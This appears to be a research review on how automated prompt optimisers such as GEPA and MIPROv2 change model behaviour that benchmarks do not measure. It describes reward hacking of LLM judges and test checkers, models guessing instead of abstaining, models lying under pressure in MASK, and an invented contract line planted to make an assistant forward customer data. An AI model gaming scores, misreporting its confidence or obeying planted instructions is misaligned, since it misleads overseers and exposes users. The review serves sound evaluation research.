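# Side effects of automated prompt optimisation on behaviour the benchmark does not measure

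## How automated prompt optimisers work and what they score

In automated prompt optimisation, a computer program writes and revises a language model's instructions. These instructions usually sit in a system prompt, which is text that a developer places before anything the user types and that applies to every conversation. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change. Developers use the method because models are sensitive to wording, trying out wordings by hand is slow, and text is often the only part of a commercial model's set-up that customers can alter.

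A prompt optimiser ranks different wordings of a prompt by their scores on a benchmark, a set of example tasks that usually come with reference answers. A scoring rule turns each response into a mark. The rule may check for an exact match with the reference answer, run code against tests, or pass the response to a second language model (an LLM judge) for grading. The benchmark used for this ranking is the optimiser's target benchmark. The developer supplies a starting prompt, and the optimiser returns a tuned prompt intended to score higher.

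The score covers only those examples under that rule. A target benchmark of school mathematics, for example, does not measure whether the model refuses harmful requests, admits ignorance instead of guessing, or ignores instructions hidden in an email. These are unmeasured behaviours, and a change in any of them between the starting prompt and the tuned prompt is a side effect. Side effects can be good or bad, and a developer who watches only the score will not notice them.

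### The loop

Tao, Wu and Wong (2026), in *SePO*, write the problem in its usual form, as a search for the best prompt p*:

> p* = the prompt p that maximises the average of S(x, y, A_p(x)) over all pairs (x, y) in D

D is the set of examples, x is an input, y is its reference answer, A_p(x) is the model's response to x under prompt p, and S is the scoring rule. Suppose two prompts produce equally good answers on every example in D, but under one of them the model will also explain how to pick a neighbour's lock. Both prompts have the same average score, so the formula gives no reason to prefer either.

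Nobody can solve this exactly, since p ranges over every possible text. Optimisers therefore search by trial, and Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, set out a general loop that most of them follow:

1. Propose a new prompt, usually with the help of a language model.
2. Run the target model under that prompt on a batch of examples.
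3. Score the responses and take the average.
4. Record the prompt and its score, so that the record can steer later proposals.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best score.

Implementations differ mainly in how they propose revisions and how they use their examples. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which a model drafts revisions based on wrong answers to training examples, validation examples are used to select the best revision, and a separate held-out set is used once, at the end, to check it. That evaluation used only 100 to 300 examples in total for training and validation. The documentation of DSPy, an open-source framework with many of these optimisers, recommends at least 300 but adds that 30 often bring substantial value.

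An average score can also hide changes within the target benchmark. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tracked individual examples in a legal classification task as an optimiser revised the prompt for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The optimiser changed the correctness of 3.1 examples per round on average when it received a report on which answers its last edit had fixed or broken, and 5.2 when it did not. This comparison was exploratory, with five runs per condition. A round that raises the average may still have broken some answers that were correct before, and the average shows only the net change.

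### Three optimisers

BootstrapFewShot, one of DSPy's optimisers, adds worked examples ("few-shot" examples) to the prompt without changing the instructions. It runs the program on a training question and scores the result. If the score passes a threshold, it saves the run, including the intermediate steps, as a demonstration. A simpler baseline, described in DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family*, takes examples straight from the data set without running a model. *DSPy* (2023), the paper that introduced the framework, reported an early gain from 33% to 82% for simple programs on GPT-3.5. Because the filter depends only on the score, a run that passes brings its tone, length and degree of confidence into the prompt along with the right answer, and the model may copy those too.

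MIPROv2 extends the MIPRO method of Opsahl-Ong and colleagues and tunes instructions and demonstrations together. It first collects several sets of demonstrations by the bootstrapping just described. A language model then drafts candidate instructions from a summary of the data, a summary of the program, some successful runs and earlier prompts with their scores. The last stage searches for the best pairing of instruction and demonstration set. *HERO* (2026) used 18 of each, which gives 324 pairings for a single prompt, too many to test thoroughly. MIPRO therefore scores a pairing on a small random batch and feeds the result to a statistical model that predicts which pairings are worth trying next (Bayesian optimisation). At intervals it scores the leading pairings on the full training set, and it returns the best of these.

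GEPA (Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) rewrites prompts using written diagnoses of what went wrong. It divides the examples into a feedback set and a selection set. In each round, it picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on a small batch from the feedback set, three examples by default. It then gives a "reflection" model the prompt, the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. The reflection model diagnoses the problems and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt scores higher than the original on the same batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on the whole selection set. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set.

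The "Pareto" in GEPA's name refers to how it chooses which prompt to revise next. Always revising the current best prompt tends to get the search stuck, so GEPA keeps every prompt that is best on at least one example, unless another prompt does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. Suppose prompt A solves examples 1 and 2, prompt B solves 1, 2 and 3, and prompt C solves only example 4. GEPA drops A because B solves everything A does and one more. It keeps C, despite its low average, because no other prompt solves example 4. GEPA then picks B with probability three quarters and C with probability one quarter, in proportion to the number of examples on which each is best.

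Agrawal and colleagues call this a multi-objective search, but each objective is the score on a single example of the same task, under the same scoring rule, rather than a separate quality such as accuracy or safety. The optimiser does not keep a prompt in the pool for making the model unusually resistant to hidden instructions unless the developer has included examples in the benchmark that test for this. It then chooses the final prompt by average score across the examples.

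The rewriting step also offers little protection. According to DSPy, GEPA by default skips examples with a perfect score during reflection, so the reflection model works from failures and has little evidence about which sentences of the old prompt were useful. *SPLICE* (2026) includes a table comparing its own method with rivals, which lists neither MIPROv2 nor GEPA as having sections the optimiser may not change, although both leave the fixed layout of input and output fields in place. The optimiser can therefore revise a sentence about safety inside the instruction as freely as any other. LangWatch, a software vendor, points out that the instructions in DSPy's tool-using agents contain the tool descriptions, so instruction optimisers rewrite those as well.

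### Two rounds with an invented prompt

Imagine an electricity supplier that wants an assistant to answer customers' questions from the text of their contracts. The target benchmark has twenty questions. Each has one correct figure or date, and a response earns a point if it contains that figure or date and no other. The starting prompt reads:

> Answer the customer's question from the contract below. If the contract does not answer it, say so and give the help desk's number. Be courteous.

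It scores 11 out of 20. In several of the failures the model replied that the contract did not settle the question, when the figure stood in an annex. The reflection model reads these and writes:

> Answer the customer's question from the contract below. Read the annexes and price tables too; the answer is nearly always there. Give the help desk's number only as a last resort. Be courteous.

This scores 15, and the optimiser keeps it. The five remaining failures are mostly replies that mention two tariffs where one was correct. In the second round the reflection model drafts two revisions. One keeps the sentence about the help desk and scores 17. The other scores 18:

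> Find the answer in the contract below, including annexes and price tables. Reply with a single figure or date and nothing else.

The optimiser returns the second, on the strength of one question in twenty. Along the way it scored none of the following:

- replies to questions that the contract does not answer, since the benchmark had none, and for which the prompt now demands a figure regardless;
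- replies to a customer who asks how to bypass the meter, or what the neighbours pay;
- the model's reaction to a line planted in an uploaded contract that tells it to forward the customer's details;
- courtesy, and whether a customer who cannot pay learns whom to ring.

Some of these behaviours may not have got worse. A model instructed to give only one figure may be harder to coax into a long explanation of meter tampering. The score of 18 out of 20 is compatible with these behaviours getting better or worse.

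Real tuned prompts show the same drift towards whatever the benchmark scores. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) used GEPA on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and raised exact-match accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8%. The tuned prompt tells the model to output only the final answer in a box. Average output fell from 1,104 tokens (word fragments) to 727, and the explanation that used to follow the reasoning disappeared. Losing the explanation is harmless on a benchmark, but a student would have lost the useful part. This was one optimisation run, and the omission was easy to see because it was in the text. *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026) prints another tuned prompt, for an instruction-following task, which ranks compliance with explicit constraints "above all else" and tells the model that a single breach makes a response wrong however good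 its factual content. The score cannot show how such an instruction affects responses to requests where the facts matter more than the format.

### What the optimisers gain

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks, including competition mathematics, multi-step question answering and delegating requests without leaking private data. GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.03 to 65.22, while MIPROv2 raised it to 58.67. For Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA raised the average from 45.23 to 54.85, and MIPROv2 raised it to 47.84. But MIPROv2 lowered Qwen3 8B's score on the AIME mathematics competition from 27.33 to 20.00, and a variant of GEPA that merges prompts lowered its score on the instruction-following benchmark IFBench from 36.90 to 28.23.

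Later work mostly confirms that tuning raises scores, but suggests that simpler methods may be enough. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, used a loop that shows a model some random examples, asks it for a prompt, scores the prompt and keeps the best one. On GPT-4.1 Mini this tied with GEPA at 61.14 on the six-benchmark average, with 55% fewer rollouts (a rollout is roughly one run of the system). GEPA scored higher on some reasoning tasks, such as multi-step question answering (65 to 59), though these results came from single runs. Chang and Chen (2026), in *Naive Prompt Optimization*, repeatedly revise a single prompt, without a pool of prompts or a Pareto set. They report preliminary results that match or beat GEPA's with fewer rollouts, and an advantage that grows as the model rewriting the prompt gets stronger.

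If most of the gain comes from the loop of proposing and selecting prompts, the question of side effects applies to that loop, whichever optimiser is used. In SePO, Tao and colleagues also optimise the prompt of the model that does the rewriting, and they judge that model by whether its revisions raise accuracy. Benchmark accuracy therefore shapes how the model rewrites prompts as well as the prompts it produces. Average accuracy on five benchmarks reached 76.38%, against 71.89% for a hand-written prompt.

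An optimiser's results depend heavily on the starting prompt. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave GEPA a defective prompt for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. Their own method reached 87.57% from the same prompt. The published version of GEPA keeps the starting prompt as a candidate and returns the candidate with the best average score. If they ran that version, the drop must have appeared on examples or repeat runs that were not used to select the prompt. GEPA can also improve a bad starting prompt. In *ESPO* (2026), it raised the average score of a deliberately weak prompt from 31.12% to 70.91%, while BootstrapFewShot, which added good examples to the bad instructions, ended slightly below the start at 29.65%.

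An optimiser sometimes returns the starting prompt unchanged, which is the only outcome that rules out side effects. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a GEPA run that used a budget of about 8,000 scorings trying to match how often people endorse one another's actions. GEPA found no improvement and returned the starting prompt byte for byte.

### Overfitting, reward hacking and side effects

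Three things can go wrong while the score goes up, and discussions of prompt optimisation often run them together.

A tuned prompt overfits when it suits the examples used in tuning but does worse on new examples of the same task. Chen's stripped-down optimiser scored 96.7 on its IFBench validation examples and 51.5 on the test set. Part of any such gap comes from luck in selecting the best-scoring prompt. If twenty prompts are each truly right half the time and each is scored independently on thirty examples, the best will score about 67% by chance. That excess of about 17 points is well short of Chen's 45-point gap, so the validation examples were probably also unlike the test set. Chen also finds that a representative sample matters more than a large one. Overfitting can be visible in the prompt's text. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for a set of command-line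 tasks grew from 5 lines to 195, with lessons that name individual tasks, file paths and error messages.

Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting a fault in the scoring, without doing the task better. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case from a deployed system in which a revised prompt adopted the vocabulary that an LLM judge favoured. The judge's pass rate for the model's rationales rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the precision with which the system identified defects did not change. New examples would not have exposed this, because the same judge would have marked them. Reward hacking is not always clearly distinct from overfitting. For example, one lesson in that 195-line prompt lists the output strings that the benchmark's checker searches for.

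A side effect needs neither fault. The tuned prompt may work just as well on fresh examples, and the scoring may be flawless, and the model may still have become readier to guess or to obey a planted instruction. In the electricity supplier's case the three would look like this:

| Failure | In the contract assistant | A test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | The prompt works for the twenty contracts and fails on a new tariff | New questions of the same kind, same scoring rule |
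| Reward hacking | The checker accepts any reply with the right digits in it, so the model recites account numbers | The same questions, with a person reading the replies |
| Side effect | The model invents a figure when the contract has none | Questions that the contract cannot answer, put to the model under both prompts |

The held-out set, the standard safeguard against overfitting, does not help with the last row. It comes from the same source as the tuning examples, so it also contains no unanswerable questions, and the same rule scores it.

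A developer can read a tuned prompt, unlike a change in a model's weights, and would notice a deleted sentence about the help desk. Reading is less reliable for catching other side effects because, as Wahi notes, a small change of text can have a large effect on behaviour. Agrawal and colleagues inverted GEPA's score so that it searched for additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt includes remarks that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy dropped from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the literal placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of the answer. They were deliberately searching for harmful edits and tested the finished prompt on only thirty problems, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary tuning does harm. But it is good evidence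 that a person cannot tell by reading an edit which behaviour it will leave unchanged.

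## Why optimising one score can change other behaviour

A system prompt applies to every conversation, so an instruction that an optimiser adds to raise a mathematics score is still there when a user asks for medical advice or pastes in a suspicious email. How much the instruction changes those responses depends on the model, and theory gives only a partial answer. It can put an upper limit on the size of a side effect if the change in the model's responses is known, and it can show how choosing prompts by score shifts unscored behaviour.

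### The intended reward and the score

The framework paper by Wahi distinguishes the intended reward R(x, y), which is how good response y to input x really is, from R̂(x, y), the score the optimiser uses. Nobody observes R directly, so developers approximate it with expert review or separately written tests. For the contract assistant, admitting that a contract does not settle a question would raise R but not R̂.

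R̂ can misjudge a quality it tries to measure, which makes reward hacking possible, or leave a quality out, which hides side effects.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain why such gaps are common with what they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. It has three parts:

- Compression: developers squeeze many qualities, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into one number, so very different responses get the same mark. A valid proof and a fabricated one can score equally.
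- Amplification: a strong search for high scores finds the places where the number and the qualities come apart, partly because high marks are cheaper to get there.
- Co-adaptation: the model and the scorer adjust to each other over time and may settle on shared blind spots.

The hypothesis comes from a survey, mostly of models trained by reinforcement learning, and organises existing findings rather than testing a new prediction. Wang and colleagues call reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". Wahi's account is more cautious and more convincing on this point, because a single number can rank responses perfectly for a given task. For example, if the measured reward R̂ equals the true reward R plus a non-zero constant, it ranks responses correctly even though every score is wrong.

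Optimising a score pushes an unmeasured behaviour in a consistent direction only if that behaviour is linked to the score in some way, as when guessing earns marks. Leaving a behaviour out of the score does not by itself push it in any direction.

### How far a behaviour can move

Two prompts can be worded differently and produce the same responses, so a useful measure of distance compares responses rather than words. Wahi uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Write P₀(y | x) for the probability of response y to input x under the starting prompt, and P₁(y | x) for its probability under the tuned prompt. The distance d is then:

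> d = the average over inputs x of the sum over responses y of P₁(y | x) · ln( P₁(y | x) / P₀(y | x) )

It is zero if the two prompts give the same distribution of responses on every input, and it grows as the tuned prompt makes previously rare responses common.

Wahi uses this distance, with a result called Pinsker's inequality, to limit how much the gap between R̂ and R can grow. The same inequality limits the rate of any behaviour. Refusals, for example, are a set of possible responses. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set, so the refusal rate cannot change by more than that. Pinsker's inequality says that total variation is at most the square root of d/2. Therefore:

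> | rate under the tuned prompt − rate under the starting prompt | ≤ √(d/2)

At a distance of 0.02, the bound allows a change of at most 10 percentage points, and at 0.5 it allows 50. At 2 or more, it allows any change. The bound is nearly exact for behaviour that occurs about half the time, since moving a refusal rate from 50% to 60% takes a distance of at least 0.0201. It is loose for rare behaviour, but the possible change can still matter. Direct calculation shows that, at a distance of 0.02, something the model does in 1% of responses could rise to about 3.6%.

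The bound holds only for the inputs included in the average of d. Suppose the benchmark is school mathematics and the tuned prompt contains a new sentence that affects responses only when a user asks about locks. The responses to the mathematics questions may not change, in which case d is zero on the benchmark. But the refusal rate on requests for help with burglary could fall from 95% to zero.

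Adding a few harmful requests to the benchmark has limited benefit. If they make up 1% of the inputs and the overall distance is 0.02, the distance on the harmful requests alone could be as high as 2, because the other 99% may contribute nothing. The bound would then allow a change of 100 points on those requests.

A developer could measure d separately on harmful requests. But that requires the model's responses to those requests under both prompts, and counting the refusals in them is simpler. Measuring d also requires the probabilities the model assigns to its responses, which Wahi notes may be unavailable for hosted models.

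### Why a limit on edits does not limit behaviour

Some developers limit how much text an optimiser may change in each round. Wahi calls this an artifact constraint, as distinct from a behavioural constraint, which limits changes in the responses. An edit limit makes revisions easier to review and reduces how much benchmark detail can enter the prompt at once, but it doesn't provide a value of d for the bound. A single permitted edit might replace a large block of text, and many small edits can add up over successive rounds.

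Short edits can also have large effects. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on 500 short factual questions. When the prompt told the models to abstain if they were less than 75% likely to be right, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply only with their answer or with "I abstain" raised abstention to 91%. Without any scoring rule in the prompt, the same line raised it from 4% to 54%.

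By contrast, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90%, with the extra line in place, changed abstention by less than one point. A reader of the two edits would probably expect the threshold to matter more, because it tells the model when to abstain.

Moon also tried a line asking for brevity, which cut abstention from 20% to 9%. In another experiment, Moon fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to abstain when unsure. At the 75% threshold, it answered only 1% of questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that to 93–94%. Brevity instructions are common in tuned prompts because they help an automatic checker find the answer. An ordinary formatting instruction can therefore greatly change how often a model abstains. Moon wrote these lines by hand and tested only open models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to larger models.

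### Farther does not always mean worse

Larger distances don't always do more harm, so developers can't rely on d to decide which tuned prompts to suspect most. Wahi gives a small example. A model has three possible responses, each equally likely at the start. All three are worthless (R = 0), but the scoring rule wrongly gives a point to response 2. The table compares two ways the probabilities could change.

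| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Distance d | Average score above true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Far change | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| Near change | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

The far change is about twenty times as distant as the near change, yet it makes the wrongly rewarded response less common, while the near change makes it more common. The Pinsker bound still holds, since it gives only the largest possible change for a given distance. The same arithmetic applies to an unmeasured behaviour if response 2 is a confident guess.

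Wahi also computes a five-response example in which the damage depends on which responses the scoring rule overvalues. If the rule overvalues a bad response that is already common, a restricted optimiser, meant as a rough stand-in for prompt tuning, raises the score from 0.75 to 0.87 while the intended reward falls from 0.31 to 0.04. Under another rule, which overvalues bad responses that are rare at the start, the restricted optimiser cannot make them common enough to do much damage, and the intended reward rises to 0.60. With a more flexible optimiser, the intended reward reaches 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 with further optimisation. The example involves no language model, so it shows only what can happen, but it counts against the idea that prompt tuning is safe because it can change less than training can.

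### How choosing by score shifts other behaviour

Even an optimiser that proposes prompts at random can change unmeasured behaviour by keeping the prompt with the best score. A simplified model gives the size of the change.

Suppose each of n candidate prompts has a score and a rate of some unmeasured behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. Assume the candidates are independent and the two quantities are jointly normal (both follow bell curves and are linearly related), with correlation r. Let σ be the standard deviation of the refusal rate across candidates.

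1. The optimiser picks the highest score. On average this lies m standard deviations above the mean score, where m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 candidates, m is about 1.87.
2. Under joint normality, a candidate whose score is z standard deviations above the mean has an expected refusal rate r × z × σ above the mean rate.
3. Putting m in place of z gives the selection drift:

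> expected shift from the candidates' average = r × σ × m

In an invented example with 20 candidate prompts, the refusal rate has a standard deviation of 4 points and a correlation of −0.5 with the benchmark score, so higher-scoring prompts tend to refuse less. The expected shift in refusal rate is −0.5 × 4 × 1.87, or −3.7 points. It would be −2.3 points with 5 candidates and −5.0 with 100, so a longer search increases the drift, though slowly. The real correlation and standard deviation depend on the model, the benchmark and the behaviour.

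With r = 0, the expected shift is zero because the score carries no information about refusals. But the chosen prompt is then effectively a random draw from the candidates, and its refusal rate typically differs from their average by about 4 points in either direction. A developer who deploys one tuned prompt exposes users to the shift from that single draw, even though the shifts would average zero over many runs.

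Chance also makes the drift hard to recognise. In the example with r = −0.5, the chosen prompt would still refuse more often than the average candidate in roughly 15% of runs. A single before-and-after comparison therefore cannot show whether the score and the behaviour are linked, although it can measure how the behaviour changed in that run.

Some evidence suggests that results vary a good deal between prompts even when nobody is selecting among them. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, introduce a measure of consistency called prompt multiplicity and report over 50% inconsistency on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a test of medical hallucination. This doesn't translate directly into a value for σ, because the overall error rate stays the same if as many answers get better as get worse.

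Real optimisers differ from the simplified model in several ways. Scores from small batches are noisy, which weakens the correlation between the measured score and the behaviour. If half the variation in scores were due to chance, a correlation of −0.5 would shrink to −0.35 and the drift would shrink to −2.6 points. In GEPA and similar optimisers, later candidates descend from earlier ones, so they are not independent, and a shift in one round can carry over into the next. Rates near 0% or 100% also cannot follow a normal distribution, and many refusal rates are near 100%.

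The formula also measures drift from the average candidate, whereas a side effect is a change from the starting prompt. If the model that writes the revisions tends to make every candidate shorter and more insistent on giving an answer, the candidates may all differ from the starting prompt before selection begins. The side effect includes that difference as well as the drift.

Wahi quotes a theorem that limits how far "best-of-n" selection can move a model's responses. The theorem covers drawing n responses under one prompt and returning the best, so it does not limit selection drift. Each candidate prompt has its own distribution of responses, which may be far from the starting prompt's.

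### A worked example: never say "I don't know"

A benchmark that rewards guessing links score to behaviour, even without assuming that anything is normally distributed. Suppose the target benchmark has 100 questions with four choices each. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. The model knows the answers to 80 questions and has no idea about the other 20.

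Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and gives one point for each correct answer, with no penalty for wrong ones. Under the starting prompt, the model correctly answers the 80 questions it knows and says it doesn't know the rest, so it scores 80. The optimiser then tries adding "Never say you don't know" to the prompt. The model now guesses on the remaining 20 questions. On average, it gets 5 of them right and scores 85, but it also gives 15 false answers where it previously gave none.

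The optimiser will almost always select the new prompt, because the score goes up unless all 20 guesses are wrong, and the chance of that is about 0.3%. A held-out set of similar questions would show the same gain.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a grader gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, abstaining never has the highest expected score, however unsure the model is. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the other, WildBench, gives partial credit at most. They discuss how developers train and choose models, but the proof depends only on the grading, so it applies equally to choosing a prompt.

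Penalising wrong answers can change which prompt the optimiser selects. Kalai and colleagues suggest deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds t. A random guess among four choices is right 25% of the time, so guessing breaks even when the penalty is one third of a point. With a full point deducted for each error, the guessing prompt would score 70 and the starting prompt 80, so the optimiser would reject the guessing prompt.

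In a later experiment, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) showed this reversal in real models. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, they gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025. They then tried a simple safeguard in which the model generates two responses and abstains if it judges them inconsistent. The safeguard reduced false answers in all four models but also reduced accuracy, for GPT-5 from 49% to 42%. When one point was deducted for each error, the safeguard raised every model's score, for GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.28. An optimiser would therefore discard the safeguard if it tuned for accuracy but keep it if it tuned for the penalised score.

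The five points gained in the worked example come from a change in when the model answers, without any gain in knowledge. According to *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), the key question when changes in incentives alter accuracy is whether the model's ability has improved or its threshold for answering has shifted. Kalai and colleagues found a real case in which OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on those factual questions because it answered almost all of them, though more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini scored higher when the prompt told both models to make their best guess.

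For an optimiser, the penalty has to be in the scoring rule. Stating the penalty in the prompt is a separate measure and less dependable. The four leading models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of three and nine points they still answered so often that they would have scored better by always abstaining. Moon's smaller models barely responded to the stated threshold.

### Other channels

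Several other features of tuned prompts could plausibly change unmeasured behaviour, and the evidence for them is uneven.

An optimiser may delete a safety instruction because it does not raise the score. Wahi mentions a deployed system in which faulty labels led to the removal of correct compliance rules. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025), however, describes a test in which optimisation made the model safer. The researchers tuned prompts for helpfulness on harmful requests, expecting the model to become easier to misuse. The helpfulness score rose, but the rate of successful attacks fell. After the first batch of harmful requests, the model rewriting the prompt had added instructions to put safety first and decline such requests.

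That result depended on the choice of score, and other scores gave very different attack rates. It also depended on the rewriting model seeing harmful requests, a cue that a benchmark of mathematics problems would not provide. The experiment is therefore good evidence that optimisers can add safety text without being told to, but weak evidence about what they do to existing safety text when the benchmark is harmless.

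Tuned prompts are often longer than the originals, and a safety instruction may have less influence when it is one line among two hundred. A later section describes tests of the effect of prompt length.

Worked examples could make a model less likely to refuse requests if none of them shows a refusal. BootstrapFewShot copies successful runs into the prompt, and on an ordinary benchmark every successful run is a helpful answer, so a prompt with eight examples would show eight answers and no refusals. This is a conjecture, and the nearest evidence comes from changing a model's weights, not its prompt. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) removed layers from small models to reduce the computation needed to run them, then retrained them to repair the damage. Before the removal, a Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. After retraining with safety examples, it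 behaved much as it had originally, but after retraining without them, it refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones.

The comparison with prompts is loose. Removing layers had already lowered refusal of unsafe requests in every model family tested, so the missing examples may not explain the initial drop, though they do explain why refusals did not return. The fall in over-refusal from 51% to 6% was also an improvement for users with harmless questions.

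Optimisation may also make a model trust tool output more, though this is conjecture. Many agent benchmarks reward finding a fact in a document or search result and using it. An optimiser may therefore add sentences such as "the answer is nearly always there" or "follow the document exactly", which could make the model more likely to obey an instruction hidden in the text. Optimisation could also have the opposite effect, because a prompt that restricts replies to a single number leaves the model less room to act on a hidden instruction.

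## What correlations between capability and safety scores show

The size of selection drift depends on r, the correlation between the benchmark score and some unmeasured behaviour across candidate prompts for one model. Researchers have mostly measured a different correlation, between general capability and safety scores across models. If more capable models also tend to be safer, a developer might hope that a prompt that raises a capability score will also improve safety, or at least not reduce it.

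### Correlating safety benchmarks with general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made the first large comparison of this kind. The title is their word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Their method has three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), and rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
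2. Using principal component analysis, they found the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. This sum is a model's capability score, and it captured 70.8% of the variation in the results. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, got 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B got −7.56.
3. They arranged every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, then computed its Spearman correlation with the capability score. Spearman's measure compares rankings. It is 1 if both scores put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

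Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated highly with capability. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability at that level is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
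|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting wording designed to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −0.50 |
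| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The benchmarks at the top mostly test what a model knows, while several lower down test what it tends to do. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, and MACHIAVELLI records how it plays a game that rewards wrongdoing. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction but warn against relying on it without measurement. WMDP is an exception because it tests knowledge but treats that knowledge as a danger. Its negative correlation is therefore close to automatic, even though a model can know the material and still refuse to share it.

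The correlation also depends on the formula used to measure a property. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, in two ways. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and one that shrinks as accuracy rises, so a more accurate model scores better even if its calibration is no better.

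In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post that accompanied the study, a reader objected that capability and safety scores may rise together simply because more capable models tend to come out later, when developers have better safety methods. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations are not causal and that they depend on which models and benchmarks are included, and added that the method makes most sense for models trained in the same way, or even from the same family. These limits weaken any inference from the table to prompt optimisation, which leaves the model unchanged.

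### Newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 give no more support than earlier ones to the idea that models become safer as they become more capable. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked a model a factual question neutrally to establish what it believes, then pressured it to state something false, for instance by asking it to write a misleading press statement. They counted a lie if the second answer contradicted the first. Across 27 models, training compute correlated with accuracy at 0.87 and with honesty at −0.60, so models trained with more compute tended to know more but lie more often under pressure.

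*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) combined scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, into a measure of knowledge and compared it with behaviour in about 20 models from 2024 and 2025. Knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. Adding newer models, for a total of about 40, changed the last two correlations to −0.16 and 0.34, though chance could produce shifts of that size.

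They also report that an apparent trade-off in their own results, between resisting harmful tasks and correctly recognising harmless behaviour, disappeared when they included more models. The correlation was −0.64 with seven models and 0.02 with 18. A quarter of random seven-model subsets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Many of the other published figures come from groups not much larger than seven models. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for educational use, reports a correlation of −0.35 between safety and general capability across nine models. This is not significant at the 5% level, which for nine models requires a correlation of about ±0.67. *AgentPerturb* (2026) disturbed the interactions of ten current agents and found that more capable models were slightly more robust, but this trend was not significant either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differed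 by one point of capability, yet on one benchmark the disturbance made one of them lose more than ten times as much performance as the other. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10 between users' ratings of models and the models' safety. The differences in sign between these studies may just be noise.

Results for prompt injection are similar. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analysed a public attack competition and found a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA score and the rate of successful attacks (p = 0.3). *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of −0.28 using a harder version of MMLU. More capable models may be slightly harder to hijack, but capability scores alone predict vulnerability poorly.

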